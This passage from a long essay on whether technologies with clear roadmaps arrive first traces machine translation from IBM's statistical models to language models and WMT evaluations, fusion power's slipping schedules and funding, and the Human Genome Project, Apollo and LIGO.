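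In the next round it divides the words again, using the new probabilities. "The" now has a 25% chance of producing *maison* and "house" has a 50% chance, so two thirds of *maison* goes to "house" and one third to "the". The estimates develop like this:

| Round | "the" produces *la* | "house" produces *maison* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 57% |
| 3 | 69% | 64% |

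Both figures keep rising towards 100%. The program matches *maison* with "house" without a dictionary, because *la* is better explained by the word that appears in both pairs. With more than a million sentence pairs, the same procedure produces a large dictionary with a probability for each entry.

Linguists did not welcome this. An anonymous reviewer of the group's 1988 conference paper wrote that the field had recognised by 1950 that Weaver's approach was mistaken, and that "the crude force of computers is not science." The early results gave sceptics some support. In a 1990 paper, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM tested their system on 73 French sentences made up of common words and judged 48% of the translations acceptable. Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist, predicted that IBM would have to put linguistics back in to get much further. The group did add some rules for word forms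 and word order.

The US defence research agency ARPA then compared IBM's Candide system with SYSTRAN on French news articles. In 1993, judges gave Candide 0.58 out of 1 for fluency and SYSTRAN 0.54. For adequacy, which measures how much of the meaning came across, SYSTRAN scored 0.74 and Candide 0.67, while human translations scored about 0.84. In about five years, IBM's small team had roughly matched a product that specialists had been improving for twenty-five.

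### From phrases to language models

Word-by-word models have trouble with expressions such as *pomme de terre*, which means "potato", not "apple of earth". In the early 2000s researchers moved to phrase-based systems, which use the word alignments to collect matching strings of several words from the two languages, then assemble new translations from them. BLEU, a formula published in 2002, also let researchers measure progress cheaply by counting how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

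Statistical systems overtook rule-based ones gradually, and the timing depended on the language pair. In a US government evaluation in 2005, Google's statistical system scored 0.51 on BLEU for Arabic to English, and SYSTRAN scored 0.11. But BLEU underrated rule-based systems because they often chose reasonable words that differed from the human translator's. In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed that human judges could prefer SYSTRAN's output to that of a statistical system with a much higher BLEU score. Google itself used SYSTRAN for most of the languages on its website until 2007. At WMT, which has compared translation systems every year since 2006, judges still ranked rule-based programs among the best from English into German in 2008 and 2009.

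Neural translation arrived in 2014 and ended the contest between rules and statistics. A neural network converts the source sentence into lists of numbers, then produces the translation one word at a time, using the source and the words it has already produced. It learns the whole process from sentence pairs, without separate alignments or phrase tables. In 2014 a Google network scored 34.8 out of 100 on BLEU for English to French, while a phrase-based system scored 33.3. In 2016, among systems restricted to WMT's official training data, the University of Edinburgh's neural systems were best or joint best in seven of the eight translation directions they entered. Google Translate began switching to neural networks the same year.

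In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design for translation that later became the basis of large language models. These models train mostly on text in one language at a time and learn to translate more or less as a by-product. By 2025 they had overtaken specialised products such as Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, which all scored below the language models on every task in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025). Entrants to the 2026 WMT contest could do without translation-specific training. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe asking two general-purpose models for a translation, telling each seven times to improve it, and having a model compare the drafts in pairs to choose the best.

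Language models also translate "the box was in the pen" correctly. Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs a great deal of general knowledge, but he assumed that somebody would have to write it all down for the machine. Language models learned enough of it from text that people had already written for other reasons.

### The dispute over human parity

In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their neural system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual judges had rated translations one sentence at a time and, on average, scored the system's no lower than those of professional translators.

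Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison that summer with professional translators as judges. The judges had no significant preference on accuracy between the human and machine translations of single sentences, but they preferred the human translations of whole articles. A system that translates each sentence separately may translate a name in two different ways or lose track of what a pronoun refers to, and judges can't notice this from one sentence. Toral and colleagues also found that half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, and such text is simpler and easier to translate back. Microsoft had met the field's standard at the time, but that standard was too easy.

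WMT has since changed its tests. The 2025 test used whole documents, only texts originally written in the source language, and passages that a program had picked out as difficult (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Professional annotators marked the errors and scored the translations. Even so, the human translations were in the winning group (the top systems that the scores could not separate) for only six of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in it for 14. In 2024, the human translations were in the winning group for seven of 11 pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

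These human translations were not always very good. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the WMT evaluations in which annotators labelled each error by type and severity. The human version came first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of three in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of the human passages contained at least one marked error. A system that beats these translations is better than the professional WMT hired, working under ordinary conditions, but not necessarily better than the best translator available.

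*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine translations had passed the human ones in accuracy but were still clearly less fluent. In 1993, by contrast, Candide was more fluent than SYSTRAN but less accurate.

Automatic scores are becoming a problem. In 2025 one system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it well below the leaders. Wu and colleagues gave older scoring programs eight translations of the same text and found that the programs picked the best one only slightly more often than chance. WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system submitted that year, except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic scores to eliminate the weaker ones.

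### Where translation still fails

*Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026) scored many systems on the texts from WMT's 2026 contest, using two language models as judges. The leading models got around 90 out of 100, and Microsoft Translator got 67. DeepSeek's model came first with 92.6, though DeepSeek also supplied one of the judges.

Machine translation still makes many mistakes on everyday material. When the same team checked its previous model on 5,000 samples from real use, 56% of the translations had at least one accuracy problem. The new model reduced the share with mistranslations by 43%, which would still leave roughly a third. Many of these errors must be small, but a reader who doesn't know the source language can't tell which ones.

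In the 2025 evaluation, transcribed speech was the hardest kind of text, probably because the transcripts already contained errors. The best systems also had trouble with slang and misspellings, and with grammatical gender in some languages. The organisers of a separate contest on terminology (WMT, 2025) thought general translation between widely used languages was nearly as good as human translation, but that translating scientific, financial and legal terms was "far from being solved".

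Grammar rules are still used for languages with little written text, which are harder for any method that learns from text. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a programme of the 2026 conference, lists an entry whose author combined existing dictionaries and adapted grammar rules for Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia. Another entry gave language models explicit linguistic knowledge.

### Who won depends on the goal

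Dostert and Bar-Hillel both stated their goals in advance, which makes the verdict less arbitrary. Dostert's goal was translation in "important functional areas", and rule-based systems reached it first. The Georgetown program was in service by 1963, SYSTRAN by 1970 and METEO by 1977, while statistical systems had no comparable use until the 2000s. Bar-Hillel's goal was fully automatic, high-quality translation on any subject. Rule-based systems never achieved it, but learned systems have now come close for the major languages.

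Eurotra and the European Commission's later system allow a tighter comparison, because the institution, the languages and the job were the same. The 1982 plan for Eurotra called for a rule-based prototype by about 1988, but none of usable quality appeared. In 2013 the Commission introduced a statistical system trained on its own translators' work. Like the crystallographers whose protein structures trained AlphaFold, most of these translators weren't trying to help a computer. Eurotra had far more people and funding in the 1980s than IBM's group did, so money doesn't explain the result.

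There was clearly no roadmap for learned translation in 1954, or when Eurotra began. The period after 2002 is harder to classify, because researchers had an inexpensive way to measure progress and an obvious way to improve their scores, which was to collect more text. But nobody in 2002 planned for neural networks to replace the phrase tables, or for language models to learn to translate without a translation programme.

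Forecasts for rule-based translation were poor. Dostert allowed three to five years, but the first regular service took about nine. Eurotra's planners had almost thirty more years of experience and still expected to need less than six. Bar-Hillel did better by asking what the list left out. His prediction about rules has held for more than sixty years, but he also applied it to all fully automatic translation, including kinds not yet invented.

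## Why has fusion power arrived later than its roadmaps said?

Nobody has built a fusion power plant yet, although a 1976 US plan aimed to have a demonstration reactor running by 1998. Governments provided only a fraction of the money the plan called for, which explains much of the delay. But several steps they did fund also took years longer than expected, because hot plasma was harder to control than physicists had thought and the machines were harder to build.

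A rival approach that nobody could have planned overtook protein simulation, but none has overtaken fusion. Fusion is therefore mainly a test of whether a roadmap makes arrival dates predictable.

### What a fusion plant has to do

Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse more readily than other fuels. The fuel has to be a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at more than 100 million degrees. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium nucleus carries a fifth of the energy and can keep the plasma hot, while the neutron carries the rest out of the plasma. A power plant would catch the neutrons in a surrounding wall and use the heat to generate electricity.

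In 1955 John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out how good the plasma has to be. Suppose a cubic metre contains *n* fuel nuclei, half of each kind, at temperature *T*. They react at a rate of $n^2\langle\sigma v\rangle/4$, where $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ measures how readily they fuse at that temperature, and each reaction gives the plasma an energy $E_\alpha$ from the helium. The plasma holds an energy of 3*nT*, which leaks away over the confinement time $\tau_E$. It can stay hot without outside heating if the helium supplies energy at least as fast as it leaks:

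$$\frac{n^2}{4}\langle\sigma v\rangle E_\alpha \ \ge\ \frac{3nT}{\tau_E} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\tau_E \ \ge\ \frac{12\,T}{\langle\sigma v\rangle E_\alpha}$$

This is the Lawson criterion for ignition, ignoring the energy the plasma radiates away. Multiplying both sides by *T* gives the triple product, $nT\tau_E$. Between about 10 and 20 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or 120 to 230 million degrees, $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ grows roughly as the square of the temperature, so the right-hand side is nearly constant and the triple product has to reach about 3 × 10²¹ keV s/m³.

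A plant can also work below ignition if it keeps heating the plasma from outside. Its gain, *Q*, is the fusion power divided by the heating power. In a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds the plasma with magnetic fields, *Q* = 1 takes a triple product of about 10²¹. A power plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and delivers half of its heaters' electricity to the plasma, needs a gain of 4 just to run the heaters. With a gain of 24, the heaters would still use a fifth of the plant's electricity.

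### A number that doubled every 20 months

The triple product gives fusion a better measure of progress than most mapped routes have. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compiled the values for dozens of machines, including these tokamaks:

| Tokamak | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| PLT, United States | 1976 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
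| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| JET, Europe | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| SPARC, United States | 2027 (planned) | about 6 × 10²¹ |
| ITER, international | 2039 (planned) | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

From T-3 to TFTR, the record rose by a factor of about 40,000 in 26 years. It doubled roughly every 20 months, faster than the number of transistors on a chip. No tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's data has beaten TFTR since, although if the trend had continued after 1995, one would have reached ITER's level in about 2000. Much of the improvement had come from building larger machines, and the next one was so expensive that governments had to share the cost.

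The triple product also has limits as a measure. Wurzel and Hsu warn that density and confinement time can make up for each other, but higher temperature cannot make up for a shortfall in either. TFTR set its triple-product record with a plasma hotter than 40 keV, well above the best temperature range, but its gain in that experiment was only 0.16. JET reached a gain of 0.63 in 1997, the highest of any tokamak, without setting a triple-product record. Wurzel and Hsu's original review, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021), calls the Lawson criterion only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes a commercial power source.

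### The dates on the roadmaps

Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who chaired the first United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955, predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades. That was a guess, since he had no list of steps. The *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) from ERDA, the US agency then responsible for energy research, set out a sequence of test machines leading to a demonstration reactor, at a cost of about $15 billion in 1978 dollars, or roughly $75 billion today.

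The planners gave several dates, depending on funding and progress. The reference case, Logic III, aimed for 1998, and the other dates in the summary ranged from 1993 to 2005. Under Logic I, which kept research at a low, steady level, they thought a practical fusion plant might never be built.

Later plans put the demonstration further away:

| Plan | Target for a demonstration plant | Years away |
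|---|---|---|
| US plan, 1976 | 1998 | 22 |
| US fusion act, 1980 | about 2000 | 20 |
| US energy strategy, as of 1992 | 2025 | 33 |
| European roadmap, 2012 | about 2050 | 38 |

The European plan came 36 years after the 1976 plan, but its target date was 52 years later. Different governments made the two plans, so the change isn't a delay in a single forecast, but planners did not become more confident as they learned more. Europe revised its roadmap in 2018 and moved its demonstration plant to some time after 2050. That plant depends on results from ITER, so a delay to ITER will probably delay the plant too.

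ITER, a very large tokamak under construction in southern France, is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as it takes in heating, but no electricity. When the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement in 2006, they expected first plasma in 2016 and construction costs of about €5 billion. Estimates later passed €20 billion, and the 2024 revision added about €5 billion more. Nobody has an exact total because the members contribute mostly components rather than cash.

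| ITER schedule | First plasma or start of research | Deuterium–tritium fuel | Years until that fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 15 |

Over the 14 years between the first and last of these schedules, the expected wait until the project uses its real fuel fell by only two years. The delay to first plasma is less serious than it looks, because the earlier plans called for a brief test, while the 2024 plan starts research with a more complete machine. Some sections of the vacuum vessel did not match their specifications closely enough to weld, and inspectors found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields. These hidden obstacles are ordinary industrial problems that a physicist's roadmap is unlikely to include.

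The current schedule is going better. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that engineers installed the seventh of the tokamak's nine sections in late November and expect to install the last two by the middle of 2027. The sixth had gone in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). This progress is encouraging, but it covers only two years of a fifteen-year schedule, and the harder commissioning work is still to come.

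### Was it the money?

Defenders of the 1976 plan usually argue that it was never funded. Fusion funding was generous in the 1970s, which *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) calls the "Golden Age" of fusion, and the decade ended with an act of Congress that called for "a '$20 billion, 20 year' effort". Dean led the writing of the 1976 plan, so he is not a neutral source, but the budgets support his account of what happened next. Congress did not provide the money, oil became cheap again, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Starpower* (1987) described tighter budgets and "a decreased sense of urgency".

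Livermore, a US national laboratory, spent about $370 million on a large magnetic device called MFTF-B, dedicated it in February 1986, and shut it down the next day without running an experiment.

US fusion funding fell short of what planners said a demonstration would need. ERDA estimated that the whole US programme, from its beginning to a working demonstration, would cost about $36 billion in 1990 dollars. By 1990 the country had spent $11 billion. Planners then thought another $18 billion might be enough if other countries shared the work, and wanted about $600 million a year by the mid-1990s for a demonstration around 2020. The *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee report on program strategy* (1992) puts the 1993 budget at $337.9 million, and Congress cut it to less than $250 million a few years later. In the mid-1990s PCAST, the US president's committee of science advisers, still cited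 a goal of about 2025 but thought the necessary budgets unlikely.

At $300 million a year, spending $18 billion would take 60 years, until 2050. By the planners' own figures, low funding alone could have delayed the demonstration from 1998 to the middle of this century. The 1976 plan was what Armstrong and colleagues call a conditional prediction, and its condition was never met. Spending stayed much closer to Logic I than to Logic III, and the planners had warned that fusion might never arrive under Logic I.

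However, even a step that governments did pay for could run late and fall short. TFTR was the main machine in the 1976 plan, and its designers hoped for a gain of about 1. Princeton finished it in 1982, but it first used a half-and-half mixture of deuterium and tritium at the end of 1993, years later than intended. Its best gain was 0.28.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Livermore, had strong political support because it also serves the US nuclear weapons programme. Its builders finished it in 2009, about six years late and at roughly three times the original cost. The campaign to reach ignition was supposed to succeed by 2012 and took until 2022. ITER has also had a lot of money, and its schedule still slipped. (Overruns like these are common in large projects of all kinds.)

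These cases suggest that full funding would have brought a demonstration reactor much earlier than 2050, but probably not by 1998. A forecaster has to predict budgets as well as physics, because governments decide every year whether to continue funding, and slow progress gives them a reason to cut it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* lists as an open question whether US fusion research is a science programme or an energy programme. If it is only a science programme, nobody has promised a power plant by any date.

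### What the physicists did not expect

The most expensive surprise for tokamaks was that plasma holds heat less well the more it is heated. Researchers discovered this around 1980, when they began heating tokamaks with powerful particle beams. By then, the designers of TFTR and the other large machines had already fixed their plans. Governments had approved four of these machines in the 1970s, before laboratories had finished the supporting research.

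Even with a roadmap, progress in fusion depended partly on an unexpected discovery. In 1982 a German team found that above a certain heating power, the plasma suddenly becomes less turbulent and holds its heat much better. Nobody had predicted this "high-confinement mode", and ITER's design relies on it. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a group in Lausanne has only now produced a model that reliably predicts how much power the change requires.

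The surprise was even larger in laser fusion. John Nuckolls, who started Livermore's work on it in the 1960s, predicted that it would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. The laboratory used two million when it finally succeeded, its director Kim Budil explained at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Nuckolls had only a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation, which left out most of the ways a fuel capsule can crumple as it implodes.

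### What the triple product leaves out

A machine could meet the Lawson criterion and still be useless as a power station. Early plans listed most of the remaining problems. The 1976 plan, for example, had separate headings for materials, tritium processing, power handling, maintenance, plant availability and economics. Planners still gave most of the money to plasma physics, because there was little point in perfecting a reactor's walls before it could hold a plasma.

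Neutrons from fusion knock atoms in the reactor's structure out of place and create helium inside the metal, which makes it swell and turn brittle. In a commercial plant, they would displace each atom in the inner wall many times a year. Engineers need an intense source of neutrons with the right energy to test materials properly. The 1976 plan included one, but fifty years later no such source is running at the necessary strength, and Europe is still building one near Granada, Spain.

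Tritium decays with a half-life of 12.3 years and hardly exists in nature. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year, more than the world's civilian stock, so it would have to make its own. It would do this by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which produces tritium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction consumes one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons always escape, so the lithium layer also needs a material such as beryllium or lead that turns one neutron into two. No fusion machine has bred its own tritium. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building SPARC, announced in *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026) that it has joined a British effort to develop tritium breeding.

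The plasma's waste heat has to leave through a narrow strip of the wall, which in ITER must withstand about 10 megawatts per square metre, roughly a sixth of the heat flow at the Sun's surface. Planners knew about the exhaust problem in the 1970s, but it proved harder than they expected. Experiments around 2010 suggested that the strip would be much narrower in large machines than designers had assumed. High-confinement plasmas also release bursts of energy that can damage the wall. Carbon tiles handled the heat well, but experiments at JET and TFTR in the 1990s showed that they absorbed too much tritium, and ITER's designers later switched to tungsten.

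A fusion plant also has to run nearly all the time to keep down the cost of its electricity. If it costs $10,000 per kilowatt to build and its owners pay 10% of that each year to lenders and shareholders, the capital alone costs 14 cents per kilowatt-hour when the plant runs 80% of the time and 23 cents when it runs 50% of the time. A machine that needs robots to replace its radioactive inner wall every few years could easily be out of service half the time. Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argued in the early 1980s in "The Trouble with Fusion" that fusion reactors would be larger, more complicated and more expensive than fission reactors of the same power. Stacey (1999), in *Commentaries on Criticisms*, replied to Lidsky and to later critics who thought the engineering problems insurmountable, but the dispute can't be settled until there is a plant to measure.

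### Lasers, twisted magnets and private companies

According to Dean's *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, researchers proposed most of the basic approaches to fusion in rough form in the 1950s. The early American favourite was the stellarator, which holds the plasma with twisted magnetic coils. Lyman Spitzer at Princeton planned a series of them, from the small Model A to a full power plant called Model D. But in 1969 the Soviet T-3 tokamak had a triple product about 200 times that of Princeton's Model C, and Princeton soon converted Model C into a tokamak. This disrupted Princeton's planned sequence, but it is weak evidence against the claim that technologies with clear roadmaps arrive first, because the Soviet team had been improving its own series of machines for years.

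Stellarators have since recovered somewhat. They can run continuously and avoid the sudden collapses that threaten tokamaks, but their coils are very hard to make. Germany's Wendelstein 7-X started in 2015, about nine years later than planned. Its triple product in 2017 was about a thirteenth of TFTR's record.

NIF has gone furthest by the simplest measure. Its 192 laser beams heat a small metal can, which fills with X-rays and crushes a capsule of fuel inside. These are the eight experiments up to April 2025 that released more energy than the laser delivered, from Wurzel and Hsu's data and IFPiLM's *Igniting the future*, an account by a Polish plasma physics institute:

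| Date | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| November 2024 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The April 2025 result was still the record in March 2026, according to *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026). But the lasers use about 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, according to the American Institute of Physics, so even the record shot released less than 3% as much energy as the lasers used. More efficient lasers would help a lot. With a laser that turned 10% of its electricity into light, a plant that converted 40% of its heat into electricity would break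 even at a gain of 25.

It would also have to shoot about 600 targets a minute, by the estimate in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Inertial Fusion Energy*, whereas NIF took more than two years to produce those eight results. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) explains that damage to NIF's optics had forced operators to limit the laser to 1.9 megajoules. Brunton, who directs the facility, expects an upgrade to produce more than 30 megajoules per shot from 2032, if it is funded.

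One change to the tokamak roadmap came from outside fusion research, and planners in 1976 could not have foreseen it. In 1986 two physicists at IBM in Zurich discovered ceramics that superconduct at much higher temperatures than earlier materials. Manufacturers later learned to make these ceramics into tapes, and magnets wound from the tapes can produce much stronger fields. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field. SPARC's field of about 12 tesla, compared with 5.3 for ITER, therefore gives it nearly 30 times the power density, so it can be far smaller.

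Commonwealth Fusion Systems started in 2018, planned to have its SPARC machine running in 2025, and now aims for 2027. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) makes the company's own case that SPARC will be the second machine, after NIF, to release more fusion energy than it takes in. Investors seem persuaded, since the company raised a further $1 billion after raising $863 million the year before (World Nuclear News, 2026). In June 2026, it announced the publication of five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, its planned power plant (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). It has also applied to connect to the grid in the 2030s (August, 2026).

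Helion, another American company, set a bolder schedule in 2023, when it agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Its machine fires two rings of plasma at each other, compresses them with magnets, and is meant to recover electricity directly from the expanding plasma. In February 2026 Helion announced that its prototype had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees. It had not demonstrated net energy by August, if Shankland is right that only NIF had. Getting from that stage to a commercial supply in two years would require faster progress than fusion has made before.

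China has a large public programme and is trying to shorten the sequence. Its EAST tokamak held a high-confinement plasma for 1,066 seconds in January 2025, although EAST's triple products are far below TFTR's. Engineers in Hefei are building BEST, a compact tokamak meant to burn deuterium and tritium, and planned to complete it in 2027. If SPARC or BEST works on time, it will reach net energy more than a decade before ITER starts using deuterium and tritium.

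### Fission and solar power got there first

German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, a few years after leading physicists had dismissed the idea of useful nuclear power. Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled chain reaction four years later, and in 1954, less than 16 years after the discovery, the Soviet Union connected a small reactor to the grid at Obninsk. The war brought in enormous resources, but fission is also physically much easier than fusion, a difference that more money could not have removed. Neutrons have no charge, so they can enter a uranium nucleus without being repelled, and a pile of uranium and graphite can sustain a reaction at room temperature.

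Solar power also missed its early target, but manufacturers can learn from making millions of identical panels, while fusion engineers may wait twenty years for the results of one machine. In 1975 the US government began a project to cut the price of solar panels to 50 cents a watt by 1986. Panels then cost around $100 a watt in today's money. Manufacturers reached the equivalent of the target roughly two decades late, and prices later fell far below it. The price has fallen by about 20% each time the total number of panels ever made has doubled, a rate that brings it to about 1% of where it started after twenty doublings. Solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024.

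Comparing fusion with fission or solar power doesn't cleanly test whether technologies with clear roadmaps arrive before those without. Nobody had a roadmap for fission or fusion in 1938, and by 1976 both solar power and fusion had plans with measurable targets. Solar power succeeded first, with a cheaper product that could be improved in small steps.

Fusion counts more clearly against the precision claim. Suppose a forecaster in 1976 had taken 22 years as the median and used the earlier worked example's narrow log-standard deviation of 0.3. The chance of still having no demonstration plant after 50 years would have been about 0.3%. With the unmapped route's spread of 1.2, it would have been 25%, so the delay would have been much less surprising. The funding defence softens this result, but only for forecasts that assumed a stated budget without estimating how likely it was to be funded.

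So far, fusion power has not arrived before the earliest dates in its roadmaps. Even the fastest path in the 1976 plan scheduled no demonstration reactor before 1990, so anyone who used the plan only to rule out fusion power in the 1980s was right.

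## When has the route with the clear roadmap come first?

The Human Genome Project, the Apollo Moon landing and the LIGO gravitational-wave detector all followed clear roadmaps and succeeded, the first two on time, but none of them had to beat an approach without a roadmap. There was something like a race between the two kinds of approach in finding longitude at sea and in making an efficient blue light-emitting diode. The approach with the clearer plan roughly tied on longitude and lost on the diode.

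### Reading the human genome

The Human Genome Project set out to determine the order of the roughly three billion bases, or chemical letters, in human DNA. The two American agencies in charge, the NIH and the Department of Energy, planned in *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990) to spend about $200 million a year for about 15 years.

Scientists had sequenced only about five million bases of human DNA, and the largest genome published in full was a virus's, with 170,000 bases. Finished sequence cost $2 to $5 per base, so the human genome would have cost $6–15 billion, but the whole budget was $3 billion. One person with the best machine could finish about 2,000 bases a day and would have needed some 4,000 years to sequence the genome.

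The machines could read only a few hundred bases at a time, so researchers also needed a way to put the pieces in order. The agencies therefore decided to map the genome before sequencing it. In the first five years, researchers would find landmarks about every 100,000 bases along each chromosome and collect overlapping stretches of DNA from known positions. Laboratories would later take one stretch at a time, break it into fragments, read them, and use their overlaps to reassemble the stretch. The maps also gave Congress something useful for its money years before the sequence was ready. In the mid-1990s NHGRI, the part of the National Institutes of Health that led the project, told Congress that the maps already put a disease gene "within reach in a matter of weeks".

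The agencies refused to start large-scale sequencing until it cost less than 50 cents a base, or $1.5 billion for the genome. They warned that improving the existing methods might not be enough, so they also funded research on alternatives, including machines that separate DNA in fine capillary tubes. These machines later did much of the sequencing. The roadmap therefore included an unsolved problem, but the planners had identified it, set a cost target and funded several possible solutions.

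Funding was a little short, and the Department of Energy reported that it had never reached the planned annual level by 1994, when it was about $170 million. Collins and Galas still found the project on track when they revised its plan three years after it began. Six centres then ran pilot studies, meant to cover about 3% of the genome, before anyone committed to the rest.

### Was Celera on a different route?

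In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, soon called Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years without first mapping it. In its whole-genome shotgun method, researchers break the entire genome into millions of random fragments, read the ends of each, and use a computer to fit the sequences together.

A simple formula shows how many reads this takes. If *N* reads of length *L* fall at random on a genome of length *G*, each base is read *c* times on average, and the chance of missing it completely is

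$$P(\text{missed}) = e^{-c}, \qquad c = \frac{NL}{G}$$

Celera made about 27 million reads of about 540 bases each, enough to cover the genome roughly five times and, in theory, miss only about 0.6% of it. This estimate doesn't account for repeats. About half of the human genome consists of sequences with many similar copies, and a computer can easily attach a fragment to the wrong copy. To limit such errors, Celera read both ends of fragments whose length it knew, so the software could check that the two reads ended up the right distance apart.

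Celera also had a clear roadmap, which was a bolder version of the public project's plan. Both projects used the same basic chemistry and could count their progress in bases. Venter's previous institute had used the shotgun method in 1995 to sequence a bacterium with 1.8 million bases, and Celera tried it on the fruit fly, with about 120 million, before publishing a human sequence. The main open question was whether the software could handle the repeated sequences in human DNA.

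The race between Celera and the public project therefore doesn't test the order claim. It is more relevant to the floor claim, since anyone who treated mapping as a necessary step in 1990 would have set the earliest possible date too late. The size of that error is hard to estimate because Celera also used the public project's data. In 2002, leaders of the public project argued that Celera's assembly had depended on those data, which Celera's scientists denied.

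Competition sped up the public project. Within months of Venter's announcement, its leaders moved their finishing date from 2005 to 2003. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000, a year ahead of the public project's schedule, according to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*.

### Finished in 2003 or in 2022?

In April 2003, NHGRI (2003) announced that the Human Genome Project was complete, more than two years early. According to the Department of Energy, it cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, while Congress had expected about $3 billion.

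The "complete" human genome sequence still had gaps. NHGRI's *2003* describes the standard for a finished sequence as at most one error in 10,000 bases, with a small number of short gaps allowed. The technology of the time could not sequence some regions. The Scientist's *The Long Road to a Complete Human Genome* puts the coverage at about 99% of the regions that contain genes, but around 8% of the whole genome was still missing, mostly long repetitive stretches. An international consortium filled these in only in 2022, using newer machines that read many thousands of bases at a time, and added a complete Y chromosome the following year.

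The 1990 plan listed the "complete sequence of human DNA" among its goals. Taken literally, that goal took 32 years instead of the planned 15. Most biologists mainly wanted the genes, so it seems fair to count the 2003 result as a success, though people make such allowances more readily for projects they already admire.

The planners also got some biology badly wrong. They expected 50,000 to 100,000 genes, and there are about 20,000. The error didn't delay the project, because the goal was to produce the sequence, and researchers could do that without knowing what it meant. The planners hoped the sequence would eventually help to treat many of the more than 4,000 genetic diseases, but they set no date for that.

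### Apollo and LIGO

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline. NASA's planners had originally considered 1967, so the public deadline gave them about two years of slack, which they needed. The Moon rocket's engines burned their fuel unstably, which took years of trial and error to fix. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts, and no Apollo crew flew until October 1968. NASA could afford to work through these problems because at its peak it received more than 4% of federal spending.

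When Kennedy called for a Moon landing, the United States had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight, and NASA had not yet decided how to get there. But the physics was well understood, and much of the work was building larger and more reliable versions of hardware that already flew. Apollo's rival, the Soviet Union, was attempting much the same thing with its own rockets.

LIGO had a harder measurement to make. A gravitational wave slightly stretches space in one direction while squeezing it in another. To detect one, physicists split a laser beam, send the halves down two four-kilometre arms at right angles, and compare the light that returns. The first wave they detected changed distances by about one part in 10²¹, so each arm changed length by roughly

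$$\Delta L \approx 10^{-21} \times 4{,}000\ \text{m} = 4 \times 10^{-18}\ \text{m}$$

This is about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

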